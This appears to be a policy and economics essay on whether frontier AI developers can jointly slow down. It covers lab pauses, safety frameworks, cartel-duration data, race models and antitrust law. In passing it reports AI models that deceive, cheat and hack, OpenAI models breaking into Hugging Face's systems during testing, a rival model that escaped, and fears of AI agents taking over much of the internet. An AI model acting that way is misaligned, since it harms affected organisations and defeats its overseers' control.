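The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the cut lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The model it released still scored more than twice as high as the previous one.

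This comes closest to not training a capability at all, and it is unusually easy to check in part, because the weights have been public since 4 November and anyone can run the model through a hacking test. Outsiders presumably can't check the 90.5% figure, which seems to come from a version that Moonshot kept to itself. Someone with the right data and some computing power could also train the missing skill back into the public model, which is much cheaper than building a new one. The removal therefore probably hinders casual misuse more than it hinders a capable group.

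### Pauses in training

OpenAI also paused some training because of the Hugging Face breach. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules, as it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that a significant number of other projects involving Astra or cybersecurity would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.

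Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This was the most dangerous rating OpenAI had ever given a model, but OpenAI did not decide to withhold it. Instead, it delayed the model and planned to release it with stronger safeguards. By November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available.

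Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, while customers kept access to its existing models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running models for users) to projects that included alignment.

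A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a less flattering explanation for the timing, asking whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that the company introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced the delay. He announced it after it had started, and outsiders had no published schedule to compare it with.

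Another commenter replied that if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. Anthropic's new shareholders are a further check, because a listed company that misleads investors about its next product risks being sued. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier. The transfer of 100 employees is also harder to explain as ordinary scheduling. The delay was probably real, but its length is uncertain because nobody outside the company knows when pretraining would otherwise have begun.

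Even a genuine six-week delay may slow AI by far less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulated the delay with its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. While the large training run waits, its researchers can keep improving their methods with the help of existing models, and the run can use those improvements when it starts.

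Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. He hopes this would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. The wait matters more than the training delay because it would apply to every new model:

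| Measure | Forecast by | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
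| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months to fully automated AI research, and 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two sets of figures are not independent. They give the same explanation for the modest effect, that researchers carry on during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain medians. These figures also rest on the generous assumption that companies would start in January 2027 and wait after every small improvement.

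These numbers are small compared with Amodei's aim. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A 14-day wait would provide about a tenth of the first extra year, by Gould and Bostock's estimate.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres per hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After seeing the 14-day offer, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

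Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction, but his group wants an immediate pause in AI research and an international agreement. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, no company can do enough alone, however sincere it is. The 14-day wait may still be useful as practice, as Lifland says, because companies and evaluators would learn how to run and check such a wait before the law required it.

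### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Several make those precautions depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It dropped this promise in February 2026. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

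Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the argument in full. The danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused while others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds three commitments that depend on competitors:

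| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
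| A competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at up to five times their cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further.

The table leaves out the case where a competitor is close behind and has weak precautions. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that case, which is the most likely to arise if American companies really are only a few months apart. Its commitments mostly apply when waiting would put Anthropic at little disadvantage, because it is far ahead or its competitors are being careful too. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and its delay in November shows that it will sometimes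 hold back without being obliged to.

Anthropic also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It can change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but does not judge the results. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, said in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their first reaction to the February rewrite was rather negative, though they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any precaution already in place.

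Anthropic has committed to match a competitor's better precautions, which is the reverse of the AdBlue agreement.

A clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025 with four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism.

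The conditions are sensible, but the public could observe only the announcement. OpenAI would judge the other conditions itself, when it had a strong commercial reason to decide that an adjustment was harmless. A single reckless competitor could also set off a chain of adjustments, with each company staying slightly more careful than the one before it. OpenAI was still using this framework when it classified Astra in September 2026, but it had announced a rewrite the month before, so the clause may be changed or dropped.

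In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind likewise warned that its adoption of the precautions might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

A developer can also make a more hopeful kind of promise, to pause if its rivals do. An article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer that expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The developer would not have to give anything up until its competitors did the same. The promise is useful mainly because competitors learn from it that they would not be stopping alone, but every company could make the same promise without any of them ever having to act on it.

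### The pacing proposal and its critics

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei's essay of 12 September turned the idea into a three-step plan. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, the companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators. Limiting progress requires rivals to cooperate, sometimes in ways that are legally difficult, and Amodei asked the government to help.

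Amodei explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023, he thought a proposed pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those problems directly. He was also alarmed by how much AI was speeding up its own development, and by the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents similar to the one involved in the breach could take over much of the internet.

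Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the move a rare moment of agreement between competing companies. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, responded favourably. Altman had already said in July that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had earlier voiced the same concern as Amodei, that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. None of these statements committed a company to a particular limit. OpenAI later proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of agreed limits, but it did not specify where the first limit would be or how to pass it, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

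Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks that Amodei means what he writes but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was not worried enough to postpone its stock market listing. (OpenAI did postpone its own listing until it could, in Altman's words, "make confident safety decisions".) Anthropic also wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would cost its competitors more.

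Amodei's words give Karpf some support. Amodei wrote that one advantage of coordination is that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel offers its members much the same thing. But a company that cared only about its lead would have asked its competitors to slow down and kept going itself. Anthropic's delay in November came before any rival had promised to match it, which is evidence against the most cynical reading, though weak evidence if Anthropic lost only a few days of progress.

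Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is stronger. The bank supervisors that Amodei took as his model work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines. An evaluator at Anthropic has no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn far less, many will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

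METR's work at Anthropic partly answers this. METR told the public that Anthropic had redacted much of its best evidence, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it, and evaluators who know this may hesitate to publish seriously damaging findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason, and those companies then take an interest in it. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it also encourages everyone to build more powerful models faster. Amodei acknowledges in his November essay that being ahead also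 speeds up the field.

### Accords and joint statements

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies also signed or issued three joint documents:

| Joint step | What the companies promised | What binds them | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (29 September) | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee | Their public word | Each company's auditor and board |
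| Paris Call (9 November) | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Their public word, with no deadlines | Outside testers, where a company uses them |
| Cryptography statement (5 December) | Restricted access to certain findings, and safeguards against helping people develop new attacks | Their public word | Possibly the US government, which knows about the findings |

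None of these promises would slow anyone's training. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord, which covers risks such as hacking and biological weapons. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

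*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) shows how differently the people involved understood the accord. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, OpenAI announced a range of more independent AI products, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems. If that report is right, a team of internal checkers would not have been enough. The accord's outside auditors and board committees could help, but only if executives cannot ignore them too.

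Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The phrase "where appropriate" leaves much to each company's discretion. Shared alerts could be more valuable, since a company that learns how a rival's model escaped can look for the same weakness in its own systems.

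The cryptography statement is the only one of the three in which companies withheld something they already had. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects things such as bank payments and private messages. They informed the US government and told the public that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat. In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

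Anthropic also changed its rules for customers in *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, to try to stop them from using its models to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company's own researchers still had access to this capability.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most cases, because publishing a working attack could do a lot of damage before people replaced the vulnerable systems. But secrecy may also leave those who need to replace the systems unsure where to start. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

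The GPT-2 episode supports her, but rivals in 2019 could work from a published paper, whereas anyone looking for these weaknesses has been told only that they exist. That still helps a competitor or a foreign government, which now knows that AI models can find such weaknesses and may find the same ones without telling anybody.

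## Whether joint restraint among AI developers would last: models and cartel data

OpenAI and Anthropic each depend on the other to keep its cryptographic findings private. Members of a price-fixing cartel depend on one another similarly, and economists have studied hundreds of cartels to find out how long they last.

### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys decades of research and puts the average life of a cartel at about five years. Many cartels collapse within a year, many others last between five and ten years, and some last for decades.

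Levenstein and Suslow later used larger samples. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) followed 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015) covered 524 American cases, with start and end dates for 490.

| Cartels | Number | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| International, 1920–1939, excluding those that the Second World War ended | 28 | 3.7 years |
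| American, prosecuted 1961–2013 | 490 | 6.2 years |
| International, convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 years |
| Japanese export cartels, legal and backed by the state, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 years |

Prosecutors seldom notice a cartel that falls apart in a few months, so these averages may be too high. But nobody knows how long undetected cartels last, and they may be the majority. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most estimates of the share that authorities uncover lie between 10% and 33%.

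A slowdown in AI might not have to last as long as a typical cartel. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and just under 10% of the 81 international cartels ended within two years. However, a cartel can meet for years with little effect on prices, and AI developers could likewise keep an agreement that no longer slowed any of them down.

### What ends them

| What ended the 81 international cartels | Number | Average life |
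|---|---|---|
| Antitrust authorities stepped in | 49 | 7.8 years |
| A member confessed in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 years |
| Producers outside the cartel grew too large | 7 | 6.4 years |
| Members cheated | 6 | 7.7 years |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 years |

A lawful agreement among AI developers would not face the most common cause of cartel breakup in this table, but it would still face the others. Levenstein and Suslow treat a confession as a decision to leave, because a member usually confesses when the cartel is no longer profitable. Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company, told the authorities about its cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, after a large outside producer had made the cartel nearly useless. It did not report another cartel whose two members controlled the whole world market.

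Cheating ends cartels less often than economists once assumed. In Levenstein and Suslow's case studies of 19 industries, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartels, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. Members usually noticed small violations and ignored or matched them.

The vitamin B6 cartel shows how fast outsiders can undo an agreement. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by mid-1994 the cartel's members had decided to abandon it.

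About a third of the 81 cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members, usually by making a company that sold too much buy from one that had sold too little. Other things being equal, these cartels had about a seventh of the risk that the others had of breaking up from within in any given year. The risk was about four times as high where members had retaliated against a cheat, and more than three times as high where one member could not cover its interest payments. These estimates come from only about 30 breakups, and compensation may partly be a sign that members already trusted one another. Still, the pattern suggests that a slowdown among AI developers would be less likely to last if it relied on the threat of a renewed race.

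### A condition for restraint to hold

A simple calculation shows what a developer would weigh before breaking an agreement. Suppose n developers each earn 1 a month while all of them hold back. A developer that secretly breaks the agreement takes the whole market and earns n a month until the others find out after L months. From then on, it earns s a month for ever. The discount factor d is the value today of a payment of 1 next month. At d = 0.98, a payment of 1 a year from now is worth about 0.78 today.

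Keeping the agreement is worth 1/(1 − d). Breaking it is worth n(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) before discovery and s·d^L/(1 − d) afterwards. Keeping it is at least as good if:

1 ≥ n(1 − d^L) + s·d^L

which rearranges to:

**d^L ≥ (n − 1)/(n − s)**

If discovery takes one month and the defector then earns nothing, this becomes d ≥ 1 − 1/n, the textbook condition that Levenstein and Suslow cite. The next table gives the longest delay in discovery, in months, that an agreement can survive when d = 0.98:

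| Developers | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.3 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

If s is 1 or more, the agreement fails no matter how patient the developers are. A developer that defects and keeps its lead after being caught ends up at least as well off as if it had complied, and it also keeps the extra profit it made in the months before it was caught.

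Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members, which ranged from 2 to 35 across the 81 cartels, made no difference to how long a cartel lasted. Every earlier study of this kind found the same. In the table, by contrast, large groups are much more fragile than small ones. Large cartels often had a trade association to keep order. The table's assumption that a defector takes the whole market may also be too strong, because an AI developer that cheated would have limited computing power and many customers would be slow to switch. If cheating only doubled the developer's profit, the row for two developers would apply to a group of any size.

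The model also makes the agreement look more stable than it would be by assuming that the other developers can respond as soon as they discover a breach. They would need time to catch up, and the defector would earn extra profit in the meantime. Rivals took up to about half a year to match GPT-2, Meena and Claude Mythos Preview. Six months of catching up would exceed the 5.8-month delay that five developers can tolerate when s is 0.5. If cheating only doubled the defector's profit, they could tolerate 20 months, which would leave 14 for discovering the breach.

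### Adding a shared danger and outsiders

The calculation leaves out the risk of disaster, which is the reason for slowing down. Suppose that breaking the agreement sets off a race, with a 2% chance each month of a disaster that ends everyone's profits, and that holding back carries no such risk. A defector then has less to gain, because a disaster may cut short the profits from its lead.

It also leaves out developers that never joined. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that an outsider catches up, after which it no longer matters which members kept the agreement. Members then care less about the future of the agreement, just as if they had become less patient. For five developers, the longest tolerable delay in months becomes:

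| | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.0 | 5.8 | None |
| Shared danger | 12.5 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Outsiders | 3.1 | 1.6 | None |
| Both | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The shared danger helps most where restraint would otherwise fail. Even if a defector's lead is permanent (s = 1), the agreement survives a delay of seven months. But outsiders remove most of that benefit. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation counts only profits. Executives who feared for their own lives would have a stronger reason to hold back.

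### Rivals and information

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, several teams race once, and a disaster leaves all of them with nothing. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. More safety makes a team slower, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

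If all developers know each other's capabilities, a leader with a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity between developers. If the leader were any more cautious, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 80%. It falls to 60% if e is 0.5, and to zero if e is 0.2. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the model's result on enmity as a reason for AI companies to work together.

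More rivals make the race more dangerous because the leader usually has a smaller lead. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

Information can also increase the danger. Two teams that know nothing about either team's capability each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. Information can raise the risk because a team that learns its rival is close behind can tell how much safety it has to give up to win.

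This result may not count against evaluators who tell companies about one another, because the teams in the model race only once and so can't use what they learn to detect a breach and respond to it. In a continuing agreement, developers need to know whether the others are keeping to the limit. An evaluator could tell them that without revealing exactly how far ahead each one is.

### Does a shared danger stop a race?

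Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied an indefinite race between two firms. Each firm can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a speed, g, that is slower than full speed. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at rate β.

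What the firms do depends on how the risk compares with the growth they would give up by slowing to the speed of safety research:

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the growth each firm gives up when both slow down, pacing cannot last.
- If it is between that figure and (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, both pacing and racing are stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still stable but a permanent race is not.

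In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, which falls between them. Two firms that start level each get 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone if it expects the other to race.

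The lower threshold is hard to meet in a fast-growing industry. If slowing down cut each AI company's annual profit growth by 20 percentage points, pacing would be in the companies' interest only if they believed that racing carried at least about an 18% chance of ruin each year. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and they note that pacing would be easier if companies also counted the harm to everyone else.

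A slowdown may also stop being in firms' interest if they put it off for too long. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, firms lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they race on despite the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh also considered the case where a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the delay before deployment reveals that progress is short enough. With the same growth figures and a constant risk, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest delay that pacing can survive about seven times as long. At a risk of 1 or more, pacing survives any delay. They conclude that embedded evaluators would make pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that sped up would soon face a response.

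This is the most useful model of pacing so far, but it is more optimistic than the real situation warrants in at least two ways. It includes no outsiders. It also assumes, in the case where firms can hide their progress, that an AI system becomes dangerous only once its developer deploys it, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, the harm cancels out of a player's decision. Players then deploy a system even when they expect to end up worse off, because letting a rival deploy first would be worse still. Neither the prospect of a larger catastrophe nor smaller disasters that serve as warnings would deter them.

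The two results differ mainly because the models differ in what a player can achieve by waiting. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, so waiting neither reduces the danger nor leaves the player with much. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down can reduce the danger for both firms, at least for a while, and its rival may slow down in return. Tan also describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide before the race starts, and cooperation is stable if the expected harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

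For now, AI developers look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms. A company that comes second by a few months still has customers, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that espionage, independent discovery and the spread of AI could prevent anyone from keeping a monopoly. But if AI models began to improve themselves quickly, a small lead could grow instead of shrinking. Then s would rise above 1, and Tan's assumptions would fit AI developers better.

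Tan suggests making developers liable for catastrophes or having the winner share its gains. Sharing would lower the reward for breaking an agreement, much as compensation schemes did in the more durable cartels.

### Games with more than one stable outcome

Researchers have also tested a simpler race on people and on AI models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the two-player version, in which each player chooses between safe and unsafe development in every round. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a one in five chance of being the last, so the race averages nine rounds. Unsafe development always gives a higher payoff in the current round, but it raises the player's risk of losing everything at the end.

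*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates which choices are stable if each player has to be either always safe or always unsafe. Only unsafe play is stable if it carries less than a 51.5% chance of losing everything, and only safe play is stable if that chance is above 92.1%. In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each player expects of the other. The lower threshold is high even though an unsafe player bears the whole risk itself. The experiment's main finding is that players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, the developer most likely to break an agreement is the one in last place.

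*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than people think and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and a lagging one that choose between racing and a moratorium. If the race ends without catastrophe, the loser still gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The smaller W is, the less either country gains by risking a catastrophe to win.

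### How the conditions apply to AI developers

Five American developers of frontier models took part in the White House accord, fewer than the average of 7.4 members in the 81 international cartels. If only these companies mattered, an agreement that evaluators could check would have a reasonable chance of lasting a year or two.

Developers outside the agreement are a bigger problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most are far from the frontier, but a single capable developer can spoil an agreement, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone.

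Chinese developers, including those that publish their models' weights, are months behind the American leaders, not years. Suppose an outsider is m months behind and keeps going at full speed, while the members slow to a fraction g of full speed. It catches up after m/(1 − g) months:

| Members' speed | Outsider 6 months behind | Outsider 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 6 months | 12 months |
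| Half speed | 12 months | 24 months |
| 80% of full speed | 30 months | 60 months |

Members can therefore keep up a mild slowdown for much longer than a pause without being overtaken, but it gains no more time in total. If an outsider is six months behind, all three options delay the members' own progress by six months. These figures may be too pessimistic, because followers learn a great deal from the leaders' products and papers. If the leaders slow down, followers have less to copy and may slow down too.

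As the cost of reaching a given capability falls, more outsiders can reach it. The two graduates who reproduced GPT-2 are an early example. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds every year. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could then reach today's frontier in about two years. In the earlier table, going from five developers to ten roughly halves the delay that an agreement can survive.

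The same progress would weaken a fixed limit on the size of training runs. On that assumption, a run at the limit after two years would achieve as much as a run nine times as large would have at the start. The members would have to keep lowering the limit and bargain again each time, and many cartels fail during such bargaining.

Developers would also keep discovering better methods while the agreement was in force. A company could obey the limit and save its discoveries for when the agreement ended. That would make leaving more attractive, because a company with the best unused ideas could pull ahead quickly once it left.

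### What outsiders could check

Most cartels worked hard to monitor their members. About 80% of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. Members of the European cartonboard cartel sent regular reports to Fides, a company in Zurich, which combined them and sent back only the totals. Members of an insulated-pipe cartel had their auditors certify their sales. An embedded evaluator could do a similar job for AI developers by seeing each company's confidential figures and telling the others only whether that company had kept to the limit.

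How much an evaluator could establish depends on what the companies agree to limit:

| What the agreement limits | How outsiders could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Anyone can see which models are on sale | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Large training runs | Compare logs of computing use with the number of chips and the electricity they draw | Runs on chips that the company rents or does not report |
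| Capability of internal models | Evaluators test the models before staff use them | Models the company does not show them |
| Better training methods | Evaluators read research records and talk to staff | Ideas that nobody has written down or tried at scale |

Large training runs are probably the best thing to limit, because they need many chips running for weeks, which is hard to hide from someone with access to a company's data centres. The logging system that Dean and Larsen proposed would help. Evaluators would also need to count the computing power that developers use for reinforcement learning after the initial run.

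Embedded evaluators could shorten the time needed to discover a breach more than any other measure in the table. Without them, rivals might learn of a secret training run only when the company released the model, months after the run began. An evaluator with an employee's access might notice within weeks, especially since Amodei wants evaluators to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished models. For five developers, that could bring the delay well below the 5.8 months in the earlier calculation, but it would not shorten the time rivals need to catch up.

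Evaluators can work only where a company or a government gives them access. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy, so the developers that most need checking may be the least willing to allow it. Evaluators also cannot prove that a company has no hidden project. They can report at most that they looked in the likely places, had the access they asked for and found nothing.

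## Whether joint restraint is legal under competition law

An agreement to slow down might be illegal even if evaluators could check it. How a court would treat it depends mainly on how closely the developers coordinated. No court appears to have ruled on a slowdown in AI, so the answers below are predictions based on older cases.

| What developers do | Section 1 of the US Sherman Act | Article 101 of the EU treaty |
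|---|---|---|
| One slows down alone | Lawful | Lawful |
| Several slow down without any contact | Lawful unless other evidence points to an agreement | Lawful if anything other than coordination plausibly explains it |
| They announce their plans publicly | Usually lawful, but risky if one invites and others accept | Risky if the announcements mainly inform rivals |
| They exchange information | Rule of reason: low risk for safety findings, high for launch plans | Similar, but sharing future plans may be illegal without proof of effects |
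| They agree on a safety standard | Rule of reason, and usually lawful if the process is fair | Usually lawful if the standard is open and voluntary |
| They agree to slow down | Probably illegal, perhaps per se | Probably illegal unless Article 101(3) exempts it |
| A law requires them to slow down | Lawful | Lawful if the law leaves them no choice |

### One firm acting alone

If a developer alone decides to delay a model, neither section 1 nor Article 101 applies, no matter how much customers wanted the model. Article 102, Europe's separate rule for dominant companies, lists limiting technical development as a possible abuse, but a developer whose rivals are a few months behind is unlikely to count as dominant.

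In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers' models undergo tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones and stops publishing related research. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same. They all resume after someone has analysed the danger and they have met certain safety thresholds.

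Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, nobody promises anything and only public pressure leads other developers to pause. Felstead assessed all four under American law and sees little legal risk in this version because there is no agreement.

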